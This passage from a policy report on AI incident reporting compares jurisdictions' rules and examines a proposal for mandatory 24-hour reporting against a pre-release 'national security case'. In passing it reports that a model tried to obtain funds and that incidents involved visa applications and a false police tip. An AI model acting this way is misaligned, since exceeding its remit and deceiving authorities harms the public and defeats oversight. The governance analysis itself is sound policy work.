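Most countries have no binding duty of this kind, so they have not had to choose how severe a penalty should be. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* covers 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no developer of the most capable models. By 30 July 2026, 16 of them had provisions in at least three of four areas: assessing risk, evaluating models, prohibiting certain practices, and reporting serious incidents. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law.

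Three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Reporting duties mostly used channels governments had set up for other purposes, so the duties fell on companies applying AI rather than those building the models. Almost none of the evaluation bodies had the power to act on their findings. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample required model developers to evaluate their models.

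The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) looked at 24 countries, using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses. Most did better at setting up institutions.

Neither survey counts duties that have both a deadline and a penalty. These are presumably rarer still, since Mengesha and colleagues found few AI-specific reporting laws of any kind.

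Provision counts are a crude measure because they give a minor guideline the same weight as a major law. Countries without a frontier developer may also expect California or the EU to do this work for them. OpenAI was slow to notify Australia, which is a good argument against relying on that.

### The case for compelling information

Ortega, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made perhaps the best case for compulsion in March 2025, more than a year before the Hugging Face hack. The proposal concerns only extreme threats to national security, such as attacks on power grids, engineered pathogens and loss of control. It has four steps:

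1. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer writes a "national security case", which uses test results to argue that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat.
2. If any later event weakens a claim in that document, the developer must tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it.
3. The agency coordinates an emergency response if one is needed. It can then investigate the cause, with access to the developer's documents and to the model.
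4. The agency can require all relevant developers to fix the weakness.

Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot meaningfully help someone without cybersecurity expertise attack critical infrastructure, then discovers the model coaching somebody through an attack on an electricity substation. The claim is in doubt, so the developer must report the event even if the attack fails. The OECD's definition would instead require staff to decide whether the event "could plausibly" cause serious harm, and they might have no power grid expert available.

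Other dangerous industries already have similar deadlines. Nuclear plants must notify their regulator within 1 to 24 hours, depending on severity, and some laboratories must tell the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours if an organism escapes containment. Airlines must notify accident investigators immediately. The nuclear regulator has also made new rules after incidents, though prompt reporting does not guarantee that they come quickly. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, it put at least two of its own staff at every plant, but new fire safety rules came five years after a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975.

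Events in 2026 strengthened the case for a power to demand information. On 10 August Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led a request for details of Anthropic's security incidents, and the company replied two weeks later. His office then sent a follow-up letter listing questions that Anthropic had not fully answered. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs, but the office still asked which models and what period these covered, and whether the three incidents the company had found were the only ones. The office also asked how one model had tried to obtain funds and how close the model came to succeeding.

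Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false police tip in October. The company may not have known about them in August, in which case a subpoena then could not have revealed them. But if Anthropic had explained exactly what its review covered, members of Congress could have seen what the company had not yet checked.

Ortega's proposal has several weaknesses, some of which the paper acknowledges. It covers only publicly released models, while many of the incidents of 2026 happened during testing. Ortega notes that developers could write similar documents for models they use internally. This extension now looks essential. The 24 hours begin only when the developer discovers the incident, and the paper doesn't specify how actively the developer should look for incidents.

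Developers would also have a reason to make as few claims as possible, since every claim creates something to report. Ortega suggests that the agency review each document before release and insist on broad claims, such as a claim that the model "does not pose unacceptable cyber-risk". This would close the loophole but bring back some of the vagueness the proposal was meant to remove. The paper does not settle how much evidence it takes to weaken a claim.

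Cost is another problem, because the agency would need staff on call at all hours who could understand an unfamiliar model and organise a response. The American testing centre's 2025 budget would have covered little of that cost.

The power to order fixes is the most controversial part, because it would turn the agency into a regulator. Legislators could instead let the agency demand only information, including documents, testimony and access to a model. A company would face a penalty for refusing or lying, but not for what it revealed. Companies would still worry about lawsuits unless the law also limited how others could use their answers. If the agency learned that a model was dangerous, it would still have to persuade someone else to stop its release.
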